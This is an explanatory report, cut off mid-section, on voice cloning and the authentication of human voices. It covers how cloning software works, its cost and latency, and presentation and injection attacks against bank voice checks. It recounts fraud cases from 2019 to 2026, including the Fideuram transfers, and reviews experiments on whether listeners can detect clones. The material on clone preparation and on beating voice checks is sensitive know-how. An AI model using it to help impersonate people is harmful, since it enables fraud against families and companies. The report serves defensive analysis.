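# Authenticating human voices after high-fidelity voice cloning

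## What does it mean to authenticate a voice?

Voice authentication means deciding whether speech comes from the person it seems to come from. People do it by ear when a relative rings. Banks, messaging apps and makers of smart speakers use speaker verification software, which compares later speech with a recording the customer made at enrolment. Both methods assume that hardly anyone else could produce that voice saying new words. That assumption was fair when a good imitation required a gifted mimic or hours of recordings, but it no longer holds. Free software can now produce a voice clone, meaning synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person, from a few seconds of recorded speech and quickly enough for a phone conversation.

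### How cloning works

Cloning software comes in two kinds. Text-to-speech turns written text into speech in a chosen person's voice. Voice conversion makes one speaker's recorded or live speech sound like another's without changing the words. Both start from a reference recording of the target, which is usually easy to find. In *From One Stolen Utterance*, Wang, Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker with no technical training who gets a single utterance of at most 15 seconds by recording the victim at a public talk or copying a clip from social media.

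The software then reduces that recording to a description of the voice. One example is ZONOS3-Mini, a text-to-speech model that the San Francisco company Zyphra released for free download in November 2026. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute et al., 2026) describes an encoder, a neural network that converts a recording into a list of 192 numbers. Training makes lists from the same person more similar and lists from different people less similar, so the numbers end up describing the speaker more than the words. A speaker verification system represents its customers by the same sort of list, known as a voiceprint, and Zyphra took its encoder design from a paper on speaker verification.

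The model then receives the new text along with the 192 numbers and predicts a stream of codes, which a neural codec (a learned compressor that rebuilds audio from a compact code) turns into sound. Zyphra's codec replaces 44,100 sound samples per second with 15 frames of ten codes each, or 150 codes. Each code picks one entry from a list of 4,096, which takes 12 bits, so a second of speech fits into 1,800 bits. Predicting 150 codes is much easier than predicting 44,100 samples. The model learned to do this from 6.1 million hours of speech, by taking one stretch of a recording as the reference and producing another stretch by the same speaker. This training lets it do the same for a speaker who was not in the training data.

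Some systems skip the list of numbers and feed the reference clip straight to the model. The Qwen team's *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that can use either the list, which suits real-time use, or the clip with its transcript, which better preserves the person's rhythm and intonation. Three seconds of audio are enough to clone a voice. In Zyphra's tests, the list gave the closer match, while the raw clip also carried over the sound of the room and microphone.

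Longer reference audio makes a voice clone more accurate, up to a point. *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026) is a report on a commercial Turkish system. It measured how closely a clone's voiceprint matched that of a real recording, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The score was 0.56 with 5 seconds of reference audio and 0.64 to 0.67 with 20 to 30 seconds. With a full minute, the generated speech was badly degraded. For a closer copy, the company trains a small set of extra weights on one to five minutes of the person's speech. This training takes about two minutes on one data-centre graphics processor (GPU) and raised the average score for four speakers from 0.66 to 0.77.

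Voice cloning is also fairly cheap. Wang and colleagues paid ElevenLabs, a large commercial provider, about $5 for 30 minutes of cloned audio, and Cochard, in *How much does ElevenLabs cost?*, lists instant cloning from $6 a month in 2026. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared systems that train on each new speaker. The commercial ones cost from about $0.73 to about $645 per voice. GPT-SoVITS, a free program, needed 30 seconds to two minutes of audio and about ten minutes of training.

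Whether a clone can hold a conversation depends on delay. For text-to-speech, the usual measure is the wait before the first sound. ZONOS3-Mini needs 85 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU, under 450 on a MacBook Air and under 800 on a Pixel 9 phone. The Qwen team reports 97 milliseconds for its smaller model.

Voice conversion is harder because it must produce output while the speaker is still talking. In *Zero-VC*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) cut the incoming speech into 20-millisecond frames. One network extracts what the speaker is saying in each frame, and a second rebuilds the frame with the target's timbre, the quality of a voice apart from its words and melody. It is difficult to remove the speaker's own timbre without losing the intonation. Earlier systems removed both and then had to estimate the pitch again, which meant waiting for later sound. Li and colleagues instead trained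 their model on speech first run through an anonymiser, a program that disguises the speaker but keeps the intonation. Their delay is one frame, or 20 milliseconds, compared with 40 to 60 milliseconds for the rival systems they list.

That 20 milliseconds leaves out computing time, so it understates the delay a little. The delay a listener would notice is the length of each chunk of speech plus the time to process it. *MeanVC* (2025) uses 160-millisecond chunks and needs another 52 milliseconds to process each one on a single core of an ordinary processor, about 212 in all. *TVTSyn* (2026) uses 60-millisecond chunks and reports a total delay of 79 milliseconds on a GPU. Without a GPU, it reports 132 milliseconds, but a second of speech takes 1.2 seconds to convert, so the output would fall further and further behind. *SynthVC* (Guo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) reports an end-to-end delay of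 77 milliseconds. The phone network adds to all of these delays, but even a fifth of a second is a short pause in a conversation.

### Three questions in one

"Is this voice real?" can mean at least three things: whose voice it is, whether a human being is producing it now, and where the recording came from. Different defences against cloning address different questions, and much of the confusion about them comes from expecting a defence designed for one question to settle another.

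Speaker verification checks a speaker's identity by measuring how similar their voice is to an enrolled voiceprint. A clone is designed to pass this comparison, so a match is weaker evidence of identity than it used to be.

Biometrics researchers treat whether a speaker is a live human as a separate question, which they call liveness. CITeR (2025), a university research centre for identification technology, compares the two checks in its teaching slides and quotes Dorothy Denning from 2001: "It is 'liveness', not secrecy, that counts." Anyone who speaks in public reveals their voice, so a voice check is only as good as its assurance that the owner is present. Two defences aim to provide that assurance: detectors, which are software that judges whether speech is human or synthetic, and challenge-response tests, which ask a live caller to do something that a cloning system is expected to do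 badly.

Whether a voice is human and whether someone is speaking now are separate questions, though. A thief can replay a genuine recording of a human voice with no live speaker. With real-time voice conversion, a live person speaks and reacts, but in somebody else's timbre. The Alania-2 service shows how easily a check can cover only half of this. Before the service trains a close copy of a voice, the owner must read out a random sentence, drawn from about three million, within 15 minutes. The software checks that the words are correct and that the voice matches the uploaded recordings. An old recording fails because it has the wrong words. A clone could read the sentence, so the company blocks its own system from synthesising any sentence that is awaiting a reading, but it can't block other people's cloning software.

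The sound of a recording alone may not reveal its origin. A watermark is an inaudible signal that a speech generator adds to its output and that matching software can later detect. A provenance record is signed data attached to a file, stating what made the file and how it was changed. The main open standard for these records is C2PA, which users see as Content Credentials. Both methods depend on someone agreeing to add the watermark or record at the start. Saygili and colleagues concede that their system does not yet watermark its speech. It labels every response as AI-generated, but the label is in data sent with the audio over the internet, so it is lost when someone plays the sound down a phone line.

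For calls, the closest thing to a record of origin is STIR/SHAKEN, a system in which phone companies sign a call to vouch for the number it shows. It does not verify who is using the phone. A call-back avoids relying on the voice at all, because the person who receives a suspicious call hangs up and calls the supposed caller on a number already known to be theirs.

Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others. Someone who can no longer speak may talk through a clone of their own voice, and a detector that flags the audio as synthetic is correct even though the words are theirs. A recording of the right person speaking live can also mislead if someone has cut a sentence out of it.

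### How a clone reaches its target

In *Realtime AI-Supported Voice Conversion (Deepfake) and its applications on Vishing*, Alobera, López and Lasa explain why voices used to be hard to fake in live calls ("vishing" is phishing by voice). An attacker could play sentences prepared in advance, which soon stopped fitting the conversation, or type replies into a text-to-speech program, which left unnatural pauses. The three work for NCC Group, a security firm that companies hire to test their defences. They trained a voice conversion model in a few hours on a laptop with a modest graphics card, using minutes of public audio of the target. The model converted the attacker's speech during a phone call that displayed a forged number. It did not change the attacker's manner of talking, so a specialist studied the target's speech rhythms beforehand and prepared scripts. The firm reports that such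 calls led to password resets and disclosures of confidential information, but it does not report how many calls failed, and it has a commercial interest in the results because it sells these tests.

Text-to-speech may be catching up here. Qwen3-TTS can start speaking before all the text has arrived, so a language model could write the replies instead of a person typing them.

A recorded message is easier to fake than a live conversation. Before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, voters received automated calls in a cloned version of President Biden's voice. The sender of such a message does not have to produce speech in real time, and can generate twenty versions and keep the best one. The listener cannot question the speaker, and can only judge the recording by ear or with a detector, or contact the supposed speaker some other way.

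On an automated bank line, a machine checks the voice. Wang and colleagues generated clones on a laptop and played them through a phone into a national bank's app, which asks customers to read out eight fresh random digits. Random digits defeat an old recording, but text-to-speech can read any digits, and some of the clones got through. Security engineers call this a presentation attack, because the fake sound goes in through the microphone. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the microphone and feeds the audio in as data. NIST, the US standards institute, advises in its digital identity guidelines (SP 800-63B-4) that whoever checks the voice should establish whether the sensor is intact, which makes injection easier to spot. A bank can feasibly do this with an app on a customer's phone. On an ordinary phone call, the bank controls nothing at the caller's end and receives only sound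 on the line, whether the voice comes from a loudspeaker or a cable.

When a recording is offered as evidence, nobody is on the line to answer a challenge, but experts can examine the file for weeks. A forged file might consist almost entirely of genuine speech, since Zyphra's researchers adapted their model to replace short spans inside an existing recording. The recording's history matters most in these cases: who made it, on what device, and who has held it since.

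### Counting the errors

Any automatic voice check produces a score and compares it with a threshold. NIST's *A Tale of Two Errors* explains that biometric systems generally score how similar a new sample is to the enrolled one and accept the person if the score is above the threshold. Such a system can make two kinds of error. The false acceptance rate is the share of impostor or fake attempts that it accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of genuine attempts that it rejects.

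Suppose a bank tests a speaker verification system on 1,000 calls from real customers and 1,000 calls from other people claiming to be them. The numbers are invented.

| Threshold | Customers turned away | False rejection rate | Impostors let in | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 10 | 1% | 80 | 8% |
| 0.50 | 30 | 3% | 30 | 3% |
| 0.60 | 90 | 9% | 5 | 0.5% |

Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.60 keeps out 25 more impostors but turns away 60 more customers. Lowering it to 0.40 has the opposite effect. At 0.50, the system accepts 3% of impostors and rejects 3% of customers, so its equal error rate (EER) is 3%. Researchers like the EER because it sums up a system in one number, with lower being better. A bank would seldom use that threshold, since a customer who has to try again costs it much less than a thief who gets in.

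Real figures are similar. Saygili and colleagues tested the Alania-2 voice check at a threshold of 0.45 and found a false rejection rate of 0.5% and a false acceptance rate of 0.45%. These rates are nearly equal, so the threshold is close to the EER point. The test was small, with 13 speakers and 84 genuine pairs. A single false rejection in 84 pairs would be 1.2%, so the 0.5% is presumably an estimate, not a count.

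The same terms apply to detectors, but with different meanings. A false acceptance is synthetic speech that the detector passes as human, and a false rejection is human speech that it flags as synthetic. A 1% EER for a detector and a 1% EER for a speaker verification system therefore measure unrelated abilities.

The kind of impostor used in a test matters even more. NIST's guidelines require a biometric system to accept no more than one impostor in 10,000, but the test uses "zero-effort" impostors, people who present their own voice, face or fingerprint as someone else's. (The guidelines rule out voice comparison altogether.) Hong and colleagues set a speaker verification system to that same rate, and clones still passed in a large share of attempts. Studies of cloning therefore separately report the attack success rate, the share of cloned samples that a system or listener accepts as the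 real person. Wang and colleagues also report the share of victims for whom at least one of several attempts succeeds. This share is always at least as high as the success rate of a single try on each victim, and it is closer to what a persistent thief can expect.

A stricter threshold may not help. Zyphra's researchers scored clones and other real recordings of the same people from 0 to 100 for similarity to the reference clip. On clean, read speech, the clones averaged 83.4 and the real recordings 70.7. On such speech, a threshold high enough to stop the typical clone would also reject the typical customer. On rougher everyday recordings, the real speakers scored slightly higher, at 79.3 to 77.3. The last stage of training partly rewarded the model for high scores on this same measure, but it raised the clones' overall average only from 79.8 to 81.2, so it explains little of their lead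 on clean speech. More likely, a person sounds a little different from one recording to the next, while a clone stays close to the clip it came from.

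## How have criminals used cloned voices?

In the best documented frauds, criminals phoned a person who could move money and used a cloned, familiar voice to settle doubts about a request that had often arrived through another channel. Most of the people known to have fooled banks' automatic voice checks were journalists and researchers testing them.

### Company frauds, 2019 to 2024

The first widely reported case dates from March 2019. The head of a British energy company took a call from a man he believed to be the chief executive of its German parent, who told him to send €220,000 to a Hungarian supplier within the hour. He recognised his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice, and he paid. The caller rang again to say the parent had reimbursed the money, then a third time to ask for another payment. No reimbursement had arrived and the third call showed an Austrian number,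 so the victim refused. The first payment had already moved from Hungary to Mexico. The company's insurer, Euler Hermes, covered the loss and described the case to The Wall Street Journal that August.

That fraud relied almost entirely on the voice. A larger one in January 2020 used a cloned voice as one part of a staged deal. The manager of a Japanese company's Hong Kong branch got a call from someone he believed was a director of the parent company. The caller said that the company was about to make an acquisition and that a lawyer would coordinate the payments. The manager already had emails that appeared to come from the director and the lawyer but were sent by the same people who made the call, and he transferred $35 million. Forbes found the case in 2021 in a court document in which investigators from the United Arab Emirates asked the United States for help tracing $400,000 of the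 money.

In early 2024, an employee in Hong Kong received a message about a confidential transaction and was suspicious of it. Criminals then invited him to a video conference, where a synthetic version of the company's finance chief confirmed the request, according to *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), an article in the Italian online newspaper Il Post. The company lost $25 million. Il Post describes the employer as a financial institution, but the British engineering firm Arup has said that it was the victim.

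In July 2024, an executive at the carmaker Ferrari received WhatsApp messages that seemed to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, though not from his usual number. They described an acquisition that called for secrecy and a signed confidentiality agreement. A phone call followed, in which the caller imitated Vigna's southern Italian accent well. According to Bloomberg, which reported the attempt that month, the executive noticed something slightly mechanical in the intonation and asked for the title of a book that Vigna had recommended a few days earlier. The caller hung up, and Ferrari lost nothing. The caller could not have learned the title from public recordings of Vigna, but the question helped only because the executive was already suspicious enough to ask it.

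### The false defence minister

In February 2025 fraudsters used the name of Guido Crosetto, Italy's defence minister, to approach some of the country's richest business people. They asked for large sums to ransom journalists kidnapped in the Middle East, but the journalists did not exist. The story gave the targets a reason why a minister would need private money and why they should not talk about it.

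Massimo Moratti, the former owner of the football club Inter Milan, paid, and as far as investigators had established that month, he was the only target who did, according to Espansione TV's *truffa del falso crosetto sentiti imprenditori e staff* (2025). The other reported targets included Giorgio Armani, Diego Della Valle, Patrizio Bertelli and members of several industrial families. Crosetto himself filed a complaint.

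Moratti's money was unusually easy to recover. Banks froze €980,000 in Dutch accounts within days and began returning it to Italy. The group had asked him for almost another million euros, but he went to the authorities instead, according to a report from the news agency ANSA carried by Espansione TV. Prosecutors placed the two Dutch account holders under investigation while they looked for the organisers.

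It is less clear how much the voice contributed. Reuters reports in *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions* (2026) that the fraudsters used AI to mimic the minister. In *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026), the Milan newspaper il Giornale lists Moratti among the earlier victims of such schemes and presents the cloned voice as what made the next big case different.

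### Calls to families

Frauds against families need a much shorter script, because a parent's fear creates most of the urgency. In January 2023 Jennifer DeStefano, a mother in Arizona, answered a call and heard sobbing that she was sure was her 15-year-old daughter's. A man then demanded $1 million for the girl's release, later reduced to $50,000. People nearby called the emergency services and DeStefano's husband, and within minutes they established that the daughter was safe. DeStefano paid nothing, and she described the call to a US Senate subcommittee that June.

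In July 2025, Sharon Brightwell of Dover, Florida, heard a voice she took for her daughter's, crying and saying that she had hit a pregnant woman while driving. A man posing as the daughter's lawyer asked for $15,000 in cash as bail, which Brightwell withdrew and handed to a driver who came to collect it. In a second call, she was told that the unborn child had died and that the family would accept $30,000 not to sue. Before she could pay again, relatives reached her real daughter, who was at work.

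In both cases someone exposed the fraud by contacting the daughter, or a person with her, through a separate channel. People around DeStefano did this while she was still on the phone. Brightwell's relatives did it after the first payment. That payment was in cash, which is much harder to recall than a bank transfer, and it involved no receiving bank that might have noticed something odd.

### Fideuram

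The largest of these cases took place over three days in February 2026 at Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's biggest lender, Intesa Sanpaolo. Fideuram manages about €450 billion for its clients. The fraud became public on 25 September, when the newspaper Corriere della Sera reported it. The most detailed account in English is *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026). It appeared on an obscure site, but it draws on a seizure decree from the Court of Milan, and its figures add up.

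On 23 February Paolo Molesini, then Fideuram's chairman, received a WhatsApp message from someone claiming to be Carlo Messina, Intesa's chief executive. The number wasn't the one Molesini had for Messina, but the tone and the references were familiar. The sender wrote that Intesa was urgently buying a foreign bank, and that the payments had to go through Fideuram to keep the deal secret. According to Il Post, the sender also said that technical problems prevented Intesa from paying directly. The sum was close to €100 million, which Il Post describes as normal for this sort of transaction and well within Fideuram's means.

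Molesini then received a phone call from someone who gave his name as Paolo Nastasi, managing partner of the Italian office of A&O Shearman, an international law firm. Molesini knew Nastasi personally and recognised the timbre of his voice, according to il Giornale, which follows Corriere's account. The real Nastasi knew nothing about the call. The cloned voice therefore belonged to an apparently independent professional who vouched for the orders, not to the man giving them. The call came with a confidentiality agreement to sign, a power of attorney that Intesa's leadership appeared to have signed, and eleven payment instructions on the law firm's letterhead.

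Some outlets describe the call differently. Zazoom Social News' *Una telefonata dall'ad di Intesa* (2026) summarises an Il Fatto Quotidiano report that was headlined as a phone call from Intesa's chief executive and opens with an AI-generated voice on a WhatsApp call. The lawyer version is better supported, because two sources gave it to Reuters and it matches Corriere's account, which most of the Italian coverage is based on.

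The fraudsters also sent a WhatsApp message to Fideuram's head of finance and treasury. Posing as the company's chief executive, they told him to expect a request from Molesini for urgent and confidential transfers, so he was expecting it when Molesini asked. A large payment at a bank should need more than one person's agreement, but here both men were relying on what the same criminals had told them. None of the published accounts describes either man calling Messina or Nastasi on a number he already had.

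The first transfer, of €4.98 million, went the same day to a Portuguese company's account at Banco BPI. Six transfers to other Portuguese companies followed on 24 February, and four more, worth €42.565 million, went to an account at the Bank of China in Hong Kong on 25 February. The eleven transfers totalled €95.18 million, which means the six on 24 February were worth about €47.6 million. More than half of the money therefore went to Portugal, although early reports said that most of it had gone to China and Hong Kong.

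Reuters and il Giornale credit Fideuram's own controls with detecting the fraud. According to Williams, Banco BPI warned Fideuram on 25 February that the transactions looked suspicious, and internal checks then uncovered the fraud. The accounts are compatible, but if the warning came first, Banco BPI's staff raised the alarm without ever having heard the lawyer's voice, judging only by the payments.

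The best available figure for Fideuram's loss is about €39.5 million. The decree's figures, as Williams reports them, account for the full €95 million: the €42.565 million sent to Hong Kong was recovered, €13.1 million was frozen at Banco BPI, and about €39.5 million was missing. La Stampa also put the loss at €39.5 million, according to Libero 24x7's *Banche, truffa con l'Ai*. Fideuram's half-year accounts support a loss of about this size, with a €38 million charge outside ordinary business and none a year earlier. The newspaper La Verità links that charge to the fraud, according to Zazoom Social News' *Truffato l’ex presidente di Fideuram Spillati 95 milioni con IA e Whatsapp* (2026). The first reports were less consistent. Reuters' sources put the recovered money at roughly €53 million and the missing money at €36 million, which leaves €6 million unexplained. A day later, il Giornale's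 *Con Whatsapp e l’IA truffate tre banche* (2026) gave €59 million recovered, which fits the total, but the same article lists only "over 40 million" blocked in China and 13 million frozen in Portugal.

Recovering the money depended on how quickly the alarm followed the transfer, because a receiving bank can stop a payment only while it is still in the account. The money sent to Hong Kong had left Italy on the day of the alarm, but much of the money sent to Portugal had left a day or two earlier. Investigators traced part of the Portuguese money through accounts in Malta, Luxembourg and the Netherlands, then a Canadian money transfer platform and two bitcoin wallets, according to Corriere's follow-up report, summarised in Zazoom Social News' *Truffa Fideuram indagato un 48enne israeliano* (2026).

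That trail led prosecutors to one suspect, a 48-year-old Israeli, though Corriere questions whether such a person exists. Williams found that a man of the same name was sentenced to 43 months in the United States in 2018. He belonged to a ring whose members posed as executives and persuaded employees to wire money for secret takeovers. Williams says the shared name proves nothing about Fideuram, but the older case does show that criminals were making money from the secret-takeover story well before voice cloning became easy.

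Molesini resigned on 12 March, citing personal reasons. Neither he nor any other Fideuram executive is under investigation, and both banks declined to comment to Reuters.

Milan prosecutors are investigating two more cases of the same kind. In May 2026 a manager at another bank, which other newspapers name as Banca Ifis, allegedly authorised about €24 million in payments after hearing a cloned voice. The money passed through Spain, Singapore, Hong Kong and Bahrain, and the authorities recovered part of it in Barcelona. A smaller bank lost about €2 million, some of which turned up in Croatia. Prosecutors have not linked the three investigations, according to il Giornale.

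### How common is it?

Individual cases show how the fraud works but not how often it happens. In April 2026, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center reported that it had received about 22,000 complaints connected with AI in 2025, with losses of about $893 million.

This figure covers AI of any kind, including fake investment promotions and invented online profiles, not only cloned voices. It also depends on what people report. It misses some cases because many victims of fraud never complain to anyone, and those who never suspect AI won't mention it. It may also include calls that human impostors made without any software but that people blamed on AI. Nobody has measured these errors well enough to say whether the figure is too low or too high overall.

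### How does anyone know the voice was synthetic?

In most of these cases, nobody outside the investigation can know for certain whether the voice was cloned. People usually infer cloning because the victim recognised the voice and the real person denies making the call. The victim's recognition is the weak part of this reasoning. Victims heard these voices over a phone, often under pressure, and usually after a message or a caller's introduction had led them to expect a particular person. Fraudsters were posing as grandchildren in trouble long before cloning existed, and sobbing hides much of what makes a voice recognisable. A capable human mimic is another possibility, particularly for a public figure with a well-known manner of speaking.

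The 2019 case rests on an inference of this kind. Rüdiger Kirsch, a fraud expert at Euler Hermes, believed that the criminals had used commercial software. He tried such a product on his own voice and found the result convincing. His experiment showed that cloning was possible at the time, but not what the caller had used. The Ferrari executive's impression of a mechanical intonation is somewhat better evidence because it suggests synthesis, not just resemblance, though it depends on what one person heard during one call.

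The evidence for a clone at Fideuram is stronger than in most cases because Molesini knew the man whose voice he heard. But Il Post reports the cloning claim in the conditional and attributes it to Corriere, and Reuters attributes it to two sources. Il Post, Reuters and il Giornale mention no recording of the call or forensic analysis. A clone is the most plausible explanation, given how cheap and good the software had become by February 2026, but the published evidence does not confirm it.

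Victims and security companies also have reasons to favour the AI explanation. For someone who has lost a large sum, blaming a perfect copy of a voice is less embarrassing than admitting they didn't call back to check, and security companies sell products against deepfakes. A particular victim may still be right, but a headline about an AI voice is weak evidence unless something else supports it.

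Some cases have better evidence of cloning. After the New Hampshire robocall, investigators had recordings to analyse, and the man who made the audio explained how he had done it. In other cases, a cloning company's records or software on a suspect's computer could establish whether the voice was cloned. But people rarely record ordinary phone calls, so a private victim will seldom have a recording to analyse.

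The doubt matters a good deal for estimating how often criminals use clones and how much a detector would have prevented. It matters much less for judging the missing check, because calling Nastasi on his usual number would have let Molesini expose a human mimic as surely as a clone.

| Case | Voice imitated | Check that failed or worked | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| British energy company, 2019 | Parent company's chief executive | No call-back before the first payment; an unfamiliar number and a missing refund stopped the second | €220,000 lost; insurer paid |
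| Hong Kong branch of a Japanese company, 2020 | Director of the parent company | Emails confirmed the call, but the same criminals sent them | $35 million sent |
| DeStefano, 2023 | Daughter | Other people located the daughter during the call | Nothing lost |
| Arup, 2024 | Finance chief, with video | A fake meeting overcame the employee's suspicion | $25 million lost |
| Ferrari, 2024 | Chief executive | A question about a recent private conversation worked | Nothing lost |
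| Moratti, 2025 | Defence minister | Failed at the first request; he reported the second, and banks froze the money | €980,000 frozen, then on its way back |
| Brightwell, 2025 | Daughter | Relatives reached the daughter, but only after the first payment | $15,000 lost |
| Fideuram, 2026 | Outside lawyer | Criminals deceived both the chairman and the finance chief; bank checks stopped part of the money | €95.18 million sent; about €39.5 million missing |

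## Can people hear that a voice is cloned?

People can't reliably hear that a voice is cloned. In experiments published in 2025 and 2026, people who knew that some of the voices were synthetic typically judged 60% to 70% of clips correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. One group that heard good clones did no better than guessing. People do much worse when they don't expect a clone, and the targets of fraud aren't warned to expect one.

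In some experiments, listeners judge whether two clips come from the same speaker, which is close to what a parent does when a crying caller sounds like their child. In others, they judge whether a single clip is human or synthetic, which few people would think to ask during a call.

### Recognising the speaker

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used both tasks in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. They cloned the voices of 220 people living in the United States with ElevenLabs, giving the software only two short recordings of each person. In the speaker task, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips with different words and said whether the same person was speaking in both. The researchers did not mention AI to them.

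When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same person, the median listener answered "same person" 83% of the time. The median was 100% for two real clips of one speaker. It was 11% for real clips of two people with similar voices, so listeners were not answering "same" to everything, even though the researchers had picked the similar voices by finding the closest voiceprints in their collection.

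An unusual voice may be harder to clone. The Acoustical Society of America's *Can Artificial Intelligence Accurately Clone Dysphonic Voices?* describes a test with 12 speakers in which cloning software copied healthy voices well but struggled with rough, strained or breathy ones.

### Telling human from synthetic speech

For the other task, Barrington and colleagues told 300 new listeners that some voices were computer-generated and played them examples of both kinds. The listeners then recognised 60.8% of the clones as synthetic and 67.4% of the real voices as human. About one in five scored no better than chance on the clones.

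*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports the largest experiment of this kind, an online game in which 1,768 players made 35,532 judgments on speech from 138 text-to-speech and voice conversion systems. Players could replay a clip as often as they liked and learned the answer after each guess. They judged 68.7% of clips correctly, including 71.2% of the synthetic ones. Older systems raise the synthetic figure. Players caught only 61.3% of clips from commercial services, close to the result for Barrington's listeners, and 65.9% from systems that predict a stream of audio codes, the design that dominates free software.

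Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that listeners could hardly tell clones from real voices. They cloned 40 speakers with ElevenLabs, using about four minutes of speech from each, and played 50 listeners one sentence per voice. The listeners judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices to be human. In a later experiment that also included generic AI voices, which imitate no specific person, the figures were 70% and 72%.

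A listener who answers "human" to everything will score perfectly on real voices without being able to tell the difference. Lavan and colleagues therefore calculated d′ ("d-prime"), a measure that separates ability from a preference for one answer:

d′ = z(share of real voices called human) − z(share of clones called human)

Here z converts a proportion into a distance, in standard deviations, from the middle of a bell curve. If listeners can't tell the two kinds of voice apart, d′ is 0. In the first experiment, 62% becomes 0.305 and 58% becomes 0.202, so d′ is about 0.10, which was not significantly different from zero. The same calculation with Barrington's averages gives about 0.7.

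| Experiment | Listeners | Synthetic speech recognised | Real speech recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | 60.8% | 67.4% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones and real voices | 50 | 42% | 62% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones when generic AI voices were also present | 50 | 30% | 72% |
| Müller and Choong, all systems | 1,768 | 71.2% | 64.1% |
| Müller and Choong, commercial services only | 1,768 | 61.3% | 64.1% |

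The way Lavan and colleagues prepared their clips probably explains much of the gap. They removed breaths, clicks and background noise from every recording and regenerated any clone with an obvious fault. In Barrington's experiment, the six clips that every listener classified correctly were all real, and they contained background noise, mouth clicks and hesitations such as "um". Without such sounds, a listener has less evidence that a voice is human. A fraudster preparing a voicemail can clean up the recording in the same way. Both teams used 2024 software, so a clone made today may be harder to recognise.

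Listeners seem better at telling clones from real recordings when the speech is spontaneous than when it is read. López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese*, tested 28 native Spanish speakers on ElevenLabs clones and the matching real recordings. The listeners judged 74.5% of Spanish interview clips correctly but only 57.5% of Spanish audiobook clips. Language mattered too, as their accuracy on Japanese interviews was only 57.7%. San Segundo, López-Jareño and colleagues (2025), in *Human perception of audio deepfakes*, report 59% accuracy overall for 54 Spanish and Japanese listeners.

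Barrington and colleagues also found that people judged longer and unscripted clips more accurately, and they suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to draw them into conversation. That advice may work less well against voice conversion, where a live human supplies the pauses and stumbles of natural talk. Both teams made their clones by feeding a transcript to text-to-speech software, which has to generate those pauses and stumbles itself.

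### What changes on a real call

Warning listeners that a voice may be cloned probably makes the biggest difference. In *Comprehensive multiparametric analysis of human deepfake speech recognition*, Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2024) disguised their experiment as a test of voice messaging. They sent 31 people in the Czech Republic five WhatsApp voice messages from a narrator. Each message made three claims about a country, and players had to find the false one. One of the messages was made with voice conversion software. The researchers had asked players to report anything out of the ordinary, but nobody questioned the clone during the game.

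In a questionnaire afterwards, 13 people mentioned poorer sound in that message, but only one suspected a fake. Once the researchers revealed that one message was cloned, 26 of the 31 picked it out. The clone wasn't very good, and 12 specialists had given it an average of 3 out of 5. Most players could hear that the message was different, but they were concentrating on the facts, and some blamed the poor quality on the medium.

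The experiment was small, and most of the players were young acquaintances of the researchers. Picking the odd one out from five messages is also easier than judging a single call. A request for money might arouse more suspicion than a quiz about India, though the frauds in Italy and Hong Kong show that a convincing story can overcome that suspicion.

Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 people to mark the parts of recordings that they thought were synthetic. Attempts to change the listeners' state of mind by varying the instructions, the emotional priming and the labels describing a clip's origin made no significant overall difference. This does not contradict the WhatsApp result, because everyone in this study was looking for synthetic speech from the start.

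In *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) tested whether distraction makes cloned voices harder to detect. Thirty people judged real and cloned newsreaders, sometimes while watching digits on a screen and pressing a button whenever a 3 followed a 1. Their accuracy was 66% with the extra task and 68% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But 19 of the 30 found doing both tasks no harder than listening alone, and the experiment didn't reproduce the distress of hearing that a daughter is in custody.

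Gohsen and colleagues compared 12 studies of how well people recognise synthetic speech, but those studies left untested much of what would matter in a fraudulent phone call. The factors the review lists include neither phone-quality sound nor emotional speech. A phone line could hide flaws in a clone, but it also strips detail from a real voice, so it isn't clear how much it would help a fraudster. Playback quality may matter. In an experiment by Malinka and colleagues, 85 people had to find the clone in pairs of clips, and those with headphones got 91.5% right, against 81.4% for those using loudspeakers. However, participants used their own equipment, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

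Listeners in several of the reviewed studies took flat or robotic delivery as a sign of synthesis and emotion as a sign of a human speaker. A fraudster could exploit this with a clone that sobs convincingly, but the studies don't report how often listeners detect such clones.

The evidence on older listeners is mixed. Barrington and colleagues found no effect of age among people from 18 to 77, but the average age was 35, which means few can have been elderly. Müller and Choong found no meaningful trend either, in a game whose players were mostly young. Lavan and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Herrmann in which older adults were less sensitive to AI-generated speech than younger ones and found it more natural. Their own experiments excluded anyone who was over 65 or reported hearing difficulties.

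### Voices people know well

Knowing a voice well, as a parent knows their child's, should help a listener detect a clone. Lavan and colleagues point out that people have detailed and robust memories of the voices of partners and friends, so a clone that deceives strangers might not deceive people who know the speaker. Most tests of this idea have used celebrity voices, and their results conflict.

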